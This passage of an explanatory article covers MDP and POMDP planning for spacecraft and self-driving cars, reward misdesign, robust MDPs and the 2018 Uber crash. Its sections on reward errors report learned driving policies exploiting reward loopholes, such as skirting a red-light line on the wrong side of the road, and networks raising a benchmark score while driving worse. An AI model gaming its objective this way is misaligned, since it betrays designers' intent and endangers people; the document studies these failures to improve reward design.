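The reward balances accuracy against sample use. A correct declaration earns 0 and a wrong one subtracts λ, a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. Running an instrument subtracts (1 − λ) times the share of the chamber it uses. With λ = 0.72, running the sequencer subtracts 0.28 × 0.89 = 0.25, so the sequencer is worth running only if it lowers the probability of a wrong declaration by at least 0.25/0.72 ≈ 0.35. With λ = 0.935, a reduction of about 0.06 is enough.

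The solver SARSOP computes the whole policy before launch. Because the belief is a single number (the probability of life), scientists can draw the policy as a coloured map of belief against volume and check every decision in advance.

Kim and colleagues compared these policies with the mission's existing plan, which fills the chamber, runs all six instruments, and declares a result if the probability of life is high or low enough. Otherwise it starts again. Each policy went through 10,000 simulated runs of 200 steps. The table shows how often each policy failed to identify life, and how often it failed to identify a lifeless sample, when material accumulated slowly and when it accumulated about three times as fast:

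| Policy | Life, slow | No life, slow | Life, fast | No life, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POMDP, λ = 0.72 | 31.7% | 31.9% | 12.9% | 18.6% |
| POMDP, λ = 0.935 | 59.4% | 59.3% | 17.5% | 17.0% |
| Existing plan | 72.4% | 68.9% | 42.1% | 43.3% |

In the slow case, the best POMDP policy raised the share of correct identifications from about 28% to 68%. But a 32% error rate is still far too high for a discovery this important. If one sample in a hundred contained life, about 98% of this policy's declarations of life would be false alarms.

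The existing plan is also a surprisingly weak comparison, since it is wrong more often than a coin toss would be. Runs that reach 200 steps without a declaration may count as errors, which would explain why every policy does so much better when material accumulates faster. If so, much of the improvement comes from reaching a conclusion sooner, not from interpreting the evidence better.

The most accurate policy often declares a result early, even with plenty of sample left to test. Kim and colleagues call this unintuitive and suggest that the low λ leads to quick decisions. With λ = 0.935, the policy gathers more evidence first, as a scientist would probably prefer, but it makes nearly twice as many errors in the slow case.

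The policy may also declare early because of a simplification in the model. Whenever the spacecraft collects more material, the model randomly determines again whether the sample contains life. Earlier readings then provide no evidence about the new sample, which gives the policy a reason to declare before collecting more. In reality, a sample that contained a cell would still contain it after more ice fell in.

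### Choosing targets at Titan

A signal from Titan, another moon of Saturn, takes about 79 minutes to reach Earth. *A physics-constrained deep reinforcement learning method for autonomous mission planning of Titan* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner for a probe orbiting Titan. Some of the probe's targets appear unexpectedly and lose half their scientific value in 3.3 to 8.3 hours. If the probe reported such a target and waited for instructions, the reply would take at least 158 minutes, and the target would have lost between 20% and 42% of its value by then.

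Li and colleagues modeled the problem as an MDP with one decision a minute. The probe can photograph a target, send data to Earth or do nothing. The state includes the value of each target, the chance of clouds over it, the battery's charge and the amount of stored data. The probe's memory holds about 20 observations, and sending one takes about 14 minutes at the reference rate. Photographing and transmitting each use more power than the generator supplies, so the probe can't do either continuously.

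A neural network learns the policy by reinforcement learning in a simulator. Before each decision, the software removes every action that current conditions rule out, such as photographing a target below the horizon or draining the battery below its safety margin. The network then chooses from the remaining actions. Each decision takes less than 3 milliseconds on a desktop processor.

In simulations of 10 days with 50 new targets a day, the planner completed 61% of the targets. The next best learned policy completed 52%, and a conventional optimiser that replanned every minute completed 49%. The optimiser looked only 36 minutes ahead and had a quarter of a second for each decision, so it might have come closer with a longer planning window or more computing time. The planner also had an advantage because it was trained in the same simulated world that Li and colleagues used for the test.

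Lu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy*, describe a comparison between an optimiser and a learned policy for scheduling a simulated satellite that photographs the Earth. The optimiser spent an hour on the schedule, while the learned policy took about 10 milliseconds per decision and could react to events. The learned policy did better when there were many requests. It earned about 80% of an upper limit on what any schedule could achieve, but only 68% when the requests clustered around cities.

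### Two learned policies in orbit

Two experiments have used reinforcement learning in space, both to control a vehicle's movements and not to plan a mission. In the first, on May 27, 2025, Chapin and colleagues tested a learned policy inside the International Space Station on Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot about 30 centimetres wide that flies using electric fans. The state consists of the robot's speed, its rate of turning, and its distance and angle from the desired position. The actions are forces and torques. Training in simulation rewarded the policy for approaching the desired position and penalized it for moving fast.

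The robot made eight manoeuvres in about seven minutes. It undocked, turned 20 degrees each way, moved half a metre and prepared to dock again. The first docking attempt failed because the robot's position error exceeded a set limit, so its software switched to the standard controller, which held it still. Chapin and colleagues suspect a fault in how the robot located itself but couldn't establish the cause. A human operator then started a second attempt, which succeeded even though the station had lost contact with the ground.

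The learned policy was less accurate than the standard controller would have been, but it stayed within the limits for a successful undocking. Chapin and colleagues argue that the benefit of learning is faster development, since engineers can train a new behaviour in minutes or hours. They also concede that nobody can yet verify such a policy as thoroughly as a traditional controller.

The second experiment took place on InnoCube, a German satellite weighing 4.2 kilograms. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to turn the satellite by changing the speed of three small wheels inside it. When a wheel speeds up in one direction, the satellite turns in the other. They trained the policy entirely in simulation, varying the satellite's resistance to turning by up to 15% so that the policy would not depend on exact figures.

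The wheels behaved worse in orbit than in the simulator. They sometimes did not respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after being switched on, and their measured speeds could jump. The policy still worked without further training, but the satellite took longer to settle. In one series of seven turns, it took 44 to 96 seconds, compared with 14 to 38 seconds in simulations of the same turns.

It ended all seven turns within 1 degree of its target on every axis. In a second series, with more varied turns, it succeeded in all six. The satellite's standard controller succeeded in three of the seven and two of the six, but its designers had not aimed for that accuracy. The original mission's most demanding task required the satellite to point only within 17 degrees of its target. The measurements also came from the satellite's own rotation sensors, with no independent check on where it was pointing.

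A separate program, the "Safety Cage", monitored the wheel speeds and the satellite's rotation and would switch the policy off if they exceeded set limits, but they never did. Operators also limited each experiment to 15 minutes. InnoCube has solar panels on all its long sides, so it could safely tumble with its controls off, and a failure would have done little harm.

Lu and colleagues reviewed 203 papers on reinforcement learning for spacecraft and found only these two demonstrations. Three of the papers describe them, including two about the Astrobee flight. Another 11 report tests with physical equipment, flight processors or flight software. The remaining 189, or 93%, are in categories made up mostly of simulations, and 131 of those used simplified or unspecified simulations or did not fit another category.

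Few of the papers use the more advanced kinds of MDP. Some studies of imaging, docking and mission planning use POMDPs, and a few others limit expected costs, for example when avoiding debris. Among the applications they examined, Lu and colleagues found no explicit robust MDPs, which plan for the worst transition model in a given set. They also found no "Bayes-adaptive" MDPs, whose state includes what the planner has learned about the transition probabilities.

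## Who sets the reward, and what if it is wrong?

An MDP planner maximises whatever reward its designers write down, so somebody has to choose a number for each trade-off between safety, time and comfort. Examples are the alert penalty in ACAS X and the weight on a wrong declaration in the Enceladus study. If the number is badly chosen, a better algorithm may do more harm because it maximises the wrong reward more exactly.

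### The price of a rover

Suppose the imaginary rover's designers had set the loss for wrecking it at L points instead of 50. For a Stuck rover, the gentle manoeuvre is worth 3.75 whatever L is. Using force once, and then going back to the usual policy, is worth

−1 − 0.1L + 0.9 × 7.75 = 5.975 − 0.1L.

Gentle is therefore the best choice only if L is more than 22.25. The designers don't need to set L precisely, since losses of 50 and 5,000 lead to the same policy, but they do need to set it on the correct side of 22.25.

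If L is 20, the planner uses force every time the rover gets stuck. The average run lasts 1.46 days instead of 2.25, but 2.4% of rovers are lost. This saves about 32 days for each rover lost. The policy is right for an operator who would accept that trade, but an operator who wouldn't has set L too low.

The discount factor can shrink a large future penalty until it no longer changes the plan. Suppose a shortcut saves the rover a day, worth 1 point, but damages a wheel in a way that is certain to wreck the rover later. With γ = 0.9 per day, a loss of 50 points 38 days ahead counts as 50 × 0.9³⁸ = 0.91 points today, so the planner takes the shortcut. With γ = 0.99, it would take the shortcut only if the wreck were at least 390 days away.

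Cars plan in much shorter steps. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reports that CIRL, a driving network from 2018, uses steps of a tenth of a second and γ = 0.9. On a straight road, each step earns the car's speed in kilometres per hour, and hitting another vehicle loses 100 points. Two steps at 60 kilometres per hour therefore earn more than a collision loses. A collision 5 seconds ahead counts as only 0.5 points now, or less than 4 if we include the lost reward from future driving. A car at this speed can stop in about 2 seconds on a dry road, so the network may still learn to brake in time, but the reward does little to encourage slowing down early for a hazard such as ice. With γ = 0.99, which eight of the ten systems in the study probably used, the same collision would count as 61 points.

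### An audit of driving rewards

Knox and colleagues collected 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten closely. Only one of the ten described its problem fully, so the team had to write to the authors for details.

Their main test compares a drive in which the car reaches its destination, one in which it drives well but crashes halfway, and one in which it stays parked. Nearly everyone would rank arriving first, staying parked second and crashing last. The researchers estimated the total undiscounted reward for each drive in the nine systems where this was possible. In seven of them, the drive that crashed scored higher than staying parked.

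One of the seven comes from the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Its reward gives 1 point for each metre of progress and deducts 0.00002 points for wrecking the car completely. A car that crashes halfway through a 1-kilometre drive scores 501, while a parked car scores 0. Almost all of the penalty for crashing is the progress the car can no longer make, and a parked car misses out on that progress too.

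The other two systems ranked the drives correctly, so the test for them was how many crashes the reward tolerates. If a car arrives with probability p and otherwise crashes, driving is as good as staying parked when

G(parked) = p G(arrive) + (1 − p) G(crash),

where G is the total reward. In a system for crossing junctions, arriving scores 0.8, staying parked −1 (because time runs out) and crashing −10.1. This gives p = 9.1/10.9 = 0.835, so a car that crashed at every sixth junction would score as well as a parked one. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, which makes one crash every 110 metres. The stricter system tolerated one crash per kilometre. By Knox and colleagues' rough estimate, that is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

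These were research systems, one of them for a racing game, and the figures depend on assumptions about speeds and distances. Low collision penalties can also be useful during training, because a learner that crashes often may learn that not moving is the safest policy. *DriveMind* (2025) reports that cars barely move when the reward is only a collision penalty, and that large safety penalties can make driving too cautious. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves.

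Low penalties are still used. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving and deducts 10 for hitting another vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Counting only these points, a car that hit a pedestrian on five trips out of eight and arrived on the other three would have a total score of zero. The method also controls risk separately, so these numbers alone don't determine how the car behaves.

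All eight teams that told Knox and colleagues how they designed their rewards had used trial and error. They trained a car, looked at how it drove, and adjusted the numbers until they were satisfied. A reward tuned this way may suit only the algorithm and scenes used to tune it. Exact weights don't always matter, though. *Driving is a Game* (2025) found that changing the weights in one planner's reward had only a minor effect on its benchmark score, while removing whole terms hurt the score more.

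Even a simple reward term can be hard to define. If the reward for progress is proportional to the distance covered, a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway scores as well as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, though Knox and colleagues would prefer the second. They suggest expressing every term in money, so that designers can add the terms without choosing arbitrary weights. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so a one-in-a-million risk of death would count as a loss of $11.60. But someone still has to choose that value and decide whose losses to include.

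### Reward shaping

Thirteen of the 19 publications also used reward shaping, which here means rewarding behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as staying in the middle of the lane or overtaking. A car that learns by trial and error may take a very long time to reach its destination by chance, and extra rewards along the way can guide it there. But the car may learn to collect the extra rewards instead of doing the task.

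Suppose the rover's designers put a waypoint halfway along the rock route and give the rover 4 points each time it gets there. Driving there and back takes 3 days, so each round trip earns a net 1 point. The rover can earn more by going back and forth forever than by going to the Goal. In the 1990s, a simulated bicycle that earned rewards for progress towards its goal learned to ride in circles for the same reason.

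Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to avoid this. The designers give every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add to each step's reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

With γ = 1, a potential of 4 at the waypoint and 0 everywhere else gives the rover 4 points on arriving and takes them away on leaving, so a round trip scores −3, as it should. Over a whole run, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving only those of the first and last states. The first state's potential is the same for every policy, so if the last state's is always zero, the shaping changes every policy's total by the same amount and the optimal policy stays the same.

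If the designers broke the condition on the last state by giving Lost a potential of 30, the rover would get back 30 of the 50 points it loses by being wrecked. The effective loss would be 20, below the threshold of 22.25, so the planner would start using force.

A good potential can let the planner find the best action by looking only one step ahead. If Φ is the true value of each state, 7.75 for Base and 3.75 for Stuck, then taking the sand from Base is worth 7 + 0.2 × 3.75 − 7.75 = 0 after one step, while taking the rock is worth −0.75, so the sand is the better choice. Designers don't know the true values in advance, but they can use an estimate, such as minus the remaining distance.

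*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves the converse, that any other change to the reward, except multiplying every reward by the same positive number, can make the optimal policy worse in some MDP. A designer who adds a different kind of bonus therefore needs to know something about the particular problem that makes the bonus safe.

Knox and colleagues found shaping in eight of the papers they examined closely, and none of the eight separated it from the true reward or discussed such a guarantee. One of them, on a racing game, reports that its cars didn't take the best line because the reward kept them in the middle of the track. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a language model writes the rewards for another racing game, and terms for staying near the centreline are among the ten most common kinds it writes.

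### Learning the reward from people

If people can't write down the right numbers, software can try to infer them. In inverse reinforcement learning, it searches for a reward that would make a person's observed behaviour on the task optimal. In preference learning, people choose the better of two drives, over many pairs, and the software fits a reward to their choices.

Many rewards can explain the same behaviour. If an expert always frees the rover gently, we learn only that the penalty for losing it is more than 22.25 points. The true penalty could be 50 or 5,000. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) explains that whether this matters depends on what the reward is used for. For the same rover on the same sand, either penalty gives the right policy. But if engineers improve the rover so that force wrecks it only once in a hundred times,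 the threshold rises to 292.25. Force is then the right choice if the penalty is 50 and the wrong one if it is 5,000, and the expert's earlier choices don't show which penalty is correct.

Asking people to compare outcomes leaves a similar gap. Nearly everyone would rather arrive ten minutes late than crash, but this answer doesn't show how many late arrivals are as bad as one crash. To learn that, the software would have to ask people to choose between risks, and psychologists have found that such choices are often inconsistent. What people are asked also matters. *DriveDPO* (2025) points out that TrajHF, a method that uses human feedback to adjust a driving network, concentrates on driving style without explicitly considering safety.

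A reward based on human judgement can also have loopholes. One driving benchmark asks people to rate up to three possible trajectories for each scene, then scores a planner by how close it is to a highly rated one after 3 and 5 seconds. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a network trained on this score could wander between those two moments without losing points, or learn to copy whichever trajectory is easiest to match. The paper's training reward therefore checks the position every second and averages over the rated trajectories.

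Knox and colleagues raise the more basic problem that nobody can fully check a learned reward without already knowing the true one. Their test with three drives can at least catch the worst errors. Combining handwritten and learned rewards may work better than using either alone. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts with a handwritten reward and uses human preferences to correct it. On a set of test problems known for misleading rewards, this did substantially better than learning a reward from preferences alone.

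### Can every goal be written as a reward?

All these methods assume that a suitable reward exists. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number received at each step.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, found tasks for which this fails if the reward depends only on the present state and action. In one, a delivery robot passes door A and then door B, and should leave a parcel at exactly one of them. Its state records only which door it is at. There are two good plans (A only, B only) and two bad ones (both, neither). Each pair of plans includes leaving a parcel once at each door and not leaving one once at each door, so the two good plans have the same combined reward as the two bad ones, whatever the rewards are. The good plans therefore can't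 both score higher than both bad ones.

The robot's designers can fix this by including in the state whether the robot has already left a parcel. Abel and colleagues provide an efficient algorithm, based on linear programming, that finds a suitable reward for a given set of states or proves that none exists. But they also show that a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments and no single reward that works in both. A designer who doesn't know where a vehicle will operate may therefore be unable to write one reward for it.

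Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, asked what a person's preferences must be like for a reward to exist. They start from four standard axioms of decision theory:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two prospects, even if only to call them equally good.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble with B in place of A.
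- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

They add a fifth, "temporal γ-indifference", which concerns delays. Suppose a coin toss decides between a good drive and a bad one, and one of the two drives would begin with a five-minute wait. If γ = 1, the person must not care which drive has the wait. More generally, adding an experience t before any two continuations multiplies the difference in their values by a fixed factor γ(t).

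Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some reward r and discount γ give every history a value u with

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

and the person always prefers the higher expected value. This is the usual discounted total, except that the discount may differ from step to step. The delivery robot's task breaks the fifth axiom, because whether leaving a parcel at door B is good depends on what happened at door A. In another of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples, a good and a bad policy differ only in a state that the vehicle never reaches. Bowling and colleagues reply that these policies have identical outcomes, so there is no reason to prefer one.

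For vehicles, continuity is probably the most contentious axiom. With a 50-point loss, force would be exactly as good as gentle if it wrecked the rover 5.2% of the time instead of 10%. Continuity requires that such a break-even point exist. No single reward can express the preferences of someone who would accept no risk of a death, however small, to save any amount of time. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops a theory for such preferences, in which the planner ranks its goals and considers a lower one only to break ties. But a car that put safety strictly first would hardly ever drive. Limits on expected harm, another alternative to penalties, can violate both independence and continuity.

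The theorem doesn't show whether people's goals satisfy the axioms. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, add that the answer also depends on what it means to prefer one policy to another. Bowling and colleagues count a policy as better if its outcomes are eventually always preferred, which Abel and Ho call a natural choice but only one of several. Even when the theorem guarantees that a reward exists, an engineer trying to find it needs consistent answers to questions about gambles with people's lives, and those are difficult to get.

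### Recent reward errors in driving

Engineers call it "reward hacking" when a system earns reward in a way its designers didn't intend. Knox and colleagues think the term unfairly blames the software for correctly optimising a faulty reward.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained a driving policy on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use it on a real car. In their simulator, a red light is a line across the lane that enters the junction, and a car that crosses the line loses points. The line doesn't extend across the oncoming lane, so the policy sometimes drove round it on the wrong side of the road. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 traffic-light violations the researchers inspected. In most of the others, the car had crossed the line before the light turned red, which the training reward didn't penalize but the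 test counted as a violation.

The reward also contained nothing about stopping at stop signs, because the map didn't distinguish them from yield signs. The policy usually stopped only if another vehicle was coming. Of its 117 stop-sign violations, 14% created a dangerous situation. Sisask and colleagues suggest an extra penalty for driving through a junction on red, but they haven't found a general way to compute whether a car has given way properly. An earlier system with a very similar traffic-light reward committed few red-light violations, so a policy doesn't always learn to exploit a loophole in its reward.

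A similar omission affects a popular benchmark, NAVSIM. Its original score is

(no at-fault collision) × (stays on the road) × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort)/12,

where each term is a number from 0 to 1. Driving in the right direction isn't included. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, compared 42 pairs of trajectories that were alike except that one of each pair was on the wrong side of the road. These travelled 8.8 metres against the traffic on average, and their scores differed from the others by about 0.00002.

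This matters more now that many researchers use the score as a reward and not only for comparison. The table shows four networks that first learned to imitate human drivers and then trained on this score or a variant of it. "Jitter" measures how much the planned path zigzags.

| Network | Score | Correct direction | Jitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, small | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
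| ReCogDrive, large | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.980 → 0.974 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

All four scores rose, but both versions of ReCogDrive got worse at keeping to the correct direction, and their planned paths became much less smooth. The comfort term barely reflects the rougher paths because the benchmark measures comfort after a simulated controller has smoothed the motion. NoRD improved on all three measures, perhaps because its lower starting score left more room to improve. The benchmark's second version includes direction of travel.

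The higher scores may still reflect some real improvement. *Keep or Roll Back?* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared ReCogDrive before and after training on the score, using an electric van. Neither the safety driver nor the operator knew which version was driving. On a route with a left-hand curve, the trained version got further in all six pairs of drives, but neither version completed the curve.

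## What if the model of the world is wrong?

A planner with a sensible reward can still choose badly if its transition model doesn't match the world. The model may contain the wrong probabilities, its state may omit something that affects what happens next, or it may leave out an event. Some planning methods allow for wrong probabilities, but they do little about missing variables and missing events, both of which contributed to two well-documented accidents involving self-driving cars.

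### How errors grow with the horizon

The rover's plan depends on the 0.2 chance of getting stuck in the sand. If the true chance is q, a rover that always takes the sand and always frees itself gently can expect

(9 − 14q)/(1 − q).

The sand yields more than the rock's 7 points on average only if q is below 2/7, or about 0.286. If a planner assumes q is 0.2 when it is really 0.4, it calculates an average of 7.75 points for the sand, but the real average is 5.67.

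It takes many tests to be sure whether q is above or below 2/7. If a copy of the rover on Earth gets stuck in 2 of 10 test crossings, the standard 95% confidence interval for q runs from 0.03 to 0.56. If it gets stuck in 20 of 100, the interval runs from 0.13 to 0.29, which still includes values above 2/7.

Over long horizons, much smaller errors can matter. The simulation lemma limits how far a model's prediction of a policy's value can be from the truth. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and R, and the model misstates the probability of any set of next states by at most δ. Then, for every policy π and every state s,

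|Vπ(s) − V̂π(s)| ≤ γδR/(1 − γ)²,

where V̂π is the value according to the model.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) gives a short proof that splits the error into two parts. The first part arises in the next step, where the model puts up to δ of the probability on the wrong states. The values of any two states differ by at most R/(1 − γ), so this part is at most γδR/(1 − γ). The second part is the error from the next state onward, discounted by γ, which is at most γE, where E is the largest error from any state. Therefore E ≤ γδR/(1 − γ) + γE, and solving for E gives the lemma.

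The planner looks roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, and the bound grows with the square of that number. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that errors in the rewards are less serious. If every reward is wrong by at most ε, the value is wrong by at most ε/(1 − γ).

As an example, take a machine that earns 1 point per step until it breaks down. The model assumes that it never breaks down, but in reality it does so with a probability of 1% per step:

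| γ | Value in the model | True value | Largest error the lemma allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50.3 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 91.0 | 9,990 |

The same 1% error takes away a twelfth of the value over a short horizon and nine-tenths over a long one. The lemma is also too pessimistic. In the last row, its bound on the error is ten times everything the machine could earn. This is because it counts some losses repeatedly, although a machine that has broken down can't break down again. Lobel and Parr's *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) replaces it with a bound that is exact, including its constants, and grows more slowly than the error in the transition probabilities. *Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* concludes that further analysis of the bound won't help much, and that engineers should instead change what they train a simulator to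 get right.

A planner also uses the model to choose between policies, which can double the loss. If the model overestimates one policy's value by E and underestimates the best policy's value by E, the planner may choose the first policy even if it is as much as 2E worse. A planner that compares many policies is likely to find one whose value the model overestimates.

### Planning for the worst model

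A robust MDP replaces the single transition model with a set of models, called the uncertainty set, and looks for the policy whose value is highest under the worst model in the set:

max over π of ( min over P in the set of Vπ under P ).

We can think of this as a game in which the planner chooses a policy and an adversary then chooses the model from a set of possible models. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* proves that just finding the worst-case value of a given policy can be NP-hard, even if each state has only one action. The difficulty arises when the adversary's choices in different states depend on each other.

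The idea of a robust MDP dates from the 1970s, but the standard treatments are two papers from 2005, one by Garud Iyengar and one by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui. They rely on "rectangular" uncertainty sets, in which the adversary chooses the probabilities for each state and action separately. The name comes from geometry: in a rectangle, any allowed width can go with any allowed height. If 𝒫(s, a) is the set of allowed probabilities for action a in state s, the values satisfy the robust Bellman equation

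V(s) = maxₐ min { Σ p(s′) [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ] : p in 𝒫(s, a) }.

This is the ordinary equation with a minimum added. Each sweep still shrinks errors by a factor of γ, so value iteration still works, but each sweep must also find the worst probabilities for every action.

Suppose the rover's engineers know only that the chance of getting stuck is between 0.1 and 0.4. Getting stuck is always worse than arriving, so the adversary chooses 0.4. Always taking the sand is then worth 5.67, and taking it once before switching to the rock is worth 6.2. Taking the rock is worth 7 whatever the adversary does, so the robust policy is to take the rock.

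An uncertainty set can also be rectangular by state only, which lets the adversary link the probabilities of different actions in the same state. The best policy may then have to choose actions at random. Suppose a rover makes endless trips from Base to one of two sites. One site has rocks worth 1 point per visit and the other has nothing, but nobody knows which is which. A rover that always goes to the same site may never earn anything. If it tosses a coin before every trip, it finds rocks half the time on average, whichever site has them. Its expected discounted total is 2.37 points if each trip out and back takes two steps and γ = 0.9. Problems with these sets take more computation because each sweep must solve a small game in every state, and *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) is about solving them faster.

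This work gives engineers a guarantee. If they build the set from data so that it contains the true model with 95% probability, then with at least that probability the robust policy's actual value will be no lower than the calculated worst case. Solving an ordinary MDP for the best estimate of the model provides no such guarantee.

### Are robust policies too cautious?

Critics object that robust policies give up too much reward. If the rover's true chance of getting stuck is 0.2, taking the rock loses 0.75 points on every trip, and the rover never collects data that would reveal the loss.

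Rectangular sets can make this worse by combining dangers that can't occur together. Suppose a drone flies at 50 kilometres per hour to a point 100 kilometres away and back, in a steady wind of up to 10 kilometres per hour along its route. A headwind on the way out is a tailwind on the way back, so the trip takes at most 2.5 + 1.67 = 4.17 hours. With a rectangular set, the adversary can choose a headwind in both directions, which makes the trip 5 hours long. The planner would then ground a drone with a 4.5-hour battery, even though it could complete the trip in any of these steady winds.

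To plan less cautiously, engineers can use a set that links the probabilities in different states. One such set, called "lightning does not strike twice", lets only a limited number of the probabilities differ from their estimates. But these sets are harder to plan with. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* proves that the robust Bellman equation gives the wrong answer for some choice of rewards, starting state and discount factor unless the set is rectangular by state once every mixture of its models is included.

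Another reply is that the caution comes from the size of the set, which the designers choose. If they could narrow its range to between 0.1 and 0.28, the robust policy would send the rover across the sand. They can also use a distributionally robust MDP, in which the adversary chooses from a limited collection of probability distributions over models. The adversary then can't always pick the single worst model, but the designers have to justify the collection instead.

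Many developers do something simpler and train a policy in simulators with randomly varied physics, as the InnoCube team did with its satellite. Lu and colleagues found no explicit robust MDPs in their review of spacecraft studies, and they point out that randomised tests are not equivalent to a robust MDP. Training with randomised physics usually rewards good average performance, and a policy can have a high average while failing badly under a few of the models.

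Learning is the most promising response, at least for a vehicle that faces the same uncertainty many times. In the example with two sites, the rover could choose one at random for its first trip and then keep going to the site that has the rocks. This plan is worth 4.29 points wherever the rocks are, compared with 2.37 for tossing a coin every time. Standard robust planning doesn't find this plan because its sets of possible models also include every mixture of the two. In the worst mixture, each trip finds rocks with probability one half at either site, so the rover can't learn which site is better.

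A Bayes-adaptive MDP, which Lu and colleagues attribute to Duff, adds to the vehicle's state everything the vehicle has learned about the transition probabilities. This makes the problem a POMDP in which the transition model is the hidden part of the state, so the planner can choose an action partly for what the vehicle will learn from it. The rover that couldn't tell firm sand from soft faced a small problem of this kind.

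Suppose every value of q between 0.1 and 0.4 is equally likely at first. The average is 0.25, which is below 2/7, so the rover tries the sand. If it gets stuck once, its estimate rises to 0.28 and it tries again. If it gets stuck a second time, the estimate rises to 0.304 and it switches to the rock. The table compares this policy with the two fixed ones:

| Policy | q = 0.1 | q = 0.2 | q = 0.4 | Average over the range |
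|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always sand | 8.44 | 7.75 | 5.67 | 7.24 |
| Sand until stuck twice, then rock | 8.43 | 7.72 | 5.88 | 7.26 |
| Always rock | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Learning adds only 0.02 points to the average here, because the rover learns very little from one journey to the Goal. Learning would help more if the rover crossed the same sand every week. The bottom row is still the best choice for an operator who cares only about the worst case.

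The Bayes-adaptive planner needs a prior, which is a probability for each possible model before seeing any data, and a bad prior can mislead it for a long time. It also has to solve a much larger problem. This rover only has to count how often it has got stuck, but if every line in the transition table is uncertain, the planner has to keep a count for each line. That is infeasible for the two-car example, which has ten billion states, so planners for larger problems have to approximate.

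### When the state leaves something out

All these methods assume that the list of states is right. As far as the public knows, neither car in the two accidents ran an explicit MDP solver. But every planner works from some description of its surroundings, and these accidents show what can happen when that description is insufficient or wrong.

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains why the software failed to predict where she was going. The software assigned each object to a class and predicted its path from its earlier positions and the typical goal of that class, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle in a lane. Whenever an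 object's class changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
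| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

She was walking steadily across the road, but each time the software reclassified her, it treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. The state then lacked the Markov property, as it does when a model leaves out a car's speed.

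The software also made no allowance for jaywalkers and never classified her as a pedestrian. If a planner gives an event zero probability, no evidence can raise it, because Bayes' rule multiplies that zero by the likelihood of the evidence and gets zero again.

The car was travelling at about 71 kilometres per hour. Under the limits Uber had set on how hard and how suddenly it could brake, it needed about 42 metres to stop. At that speed, it covered 42 metres in 2.1 seconds. The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed braking for another second because Uber had added a delay to guard against false alarms.

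Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that its revised system would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. That would have left plenty of time to stop. However, this is Uber's own assessment, and the changes went well beyond the tracking history.

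The NTSB named the safety driver's inattention, rather than the software, as the probable cause. She was looking at her phone and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The NTSB listed Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber's setup also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Volvo, which made the car, simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, and its emergency braking avoided her in 17 of them.

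### When the model lacks an event

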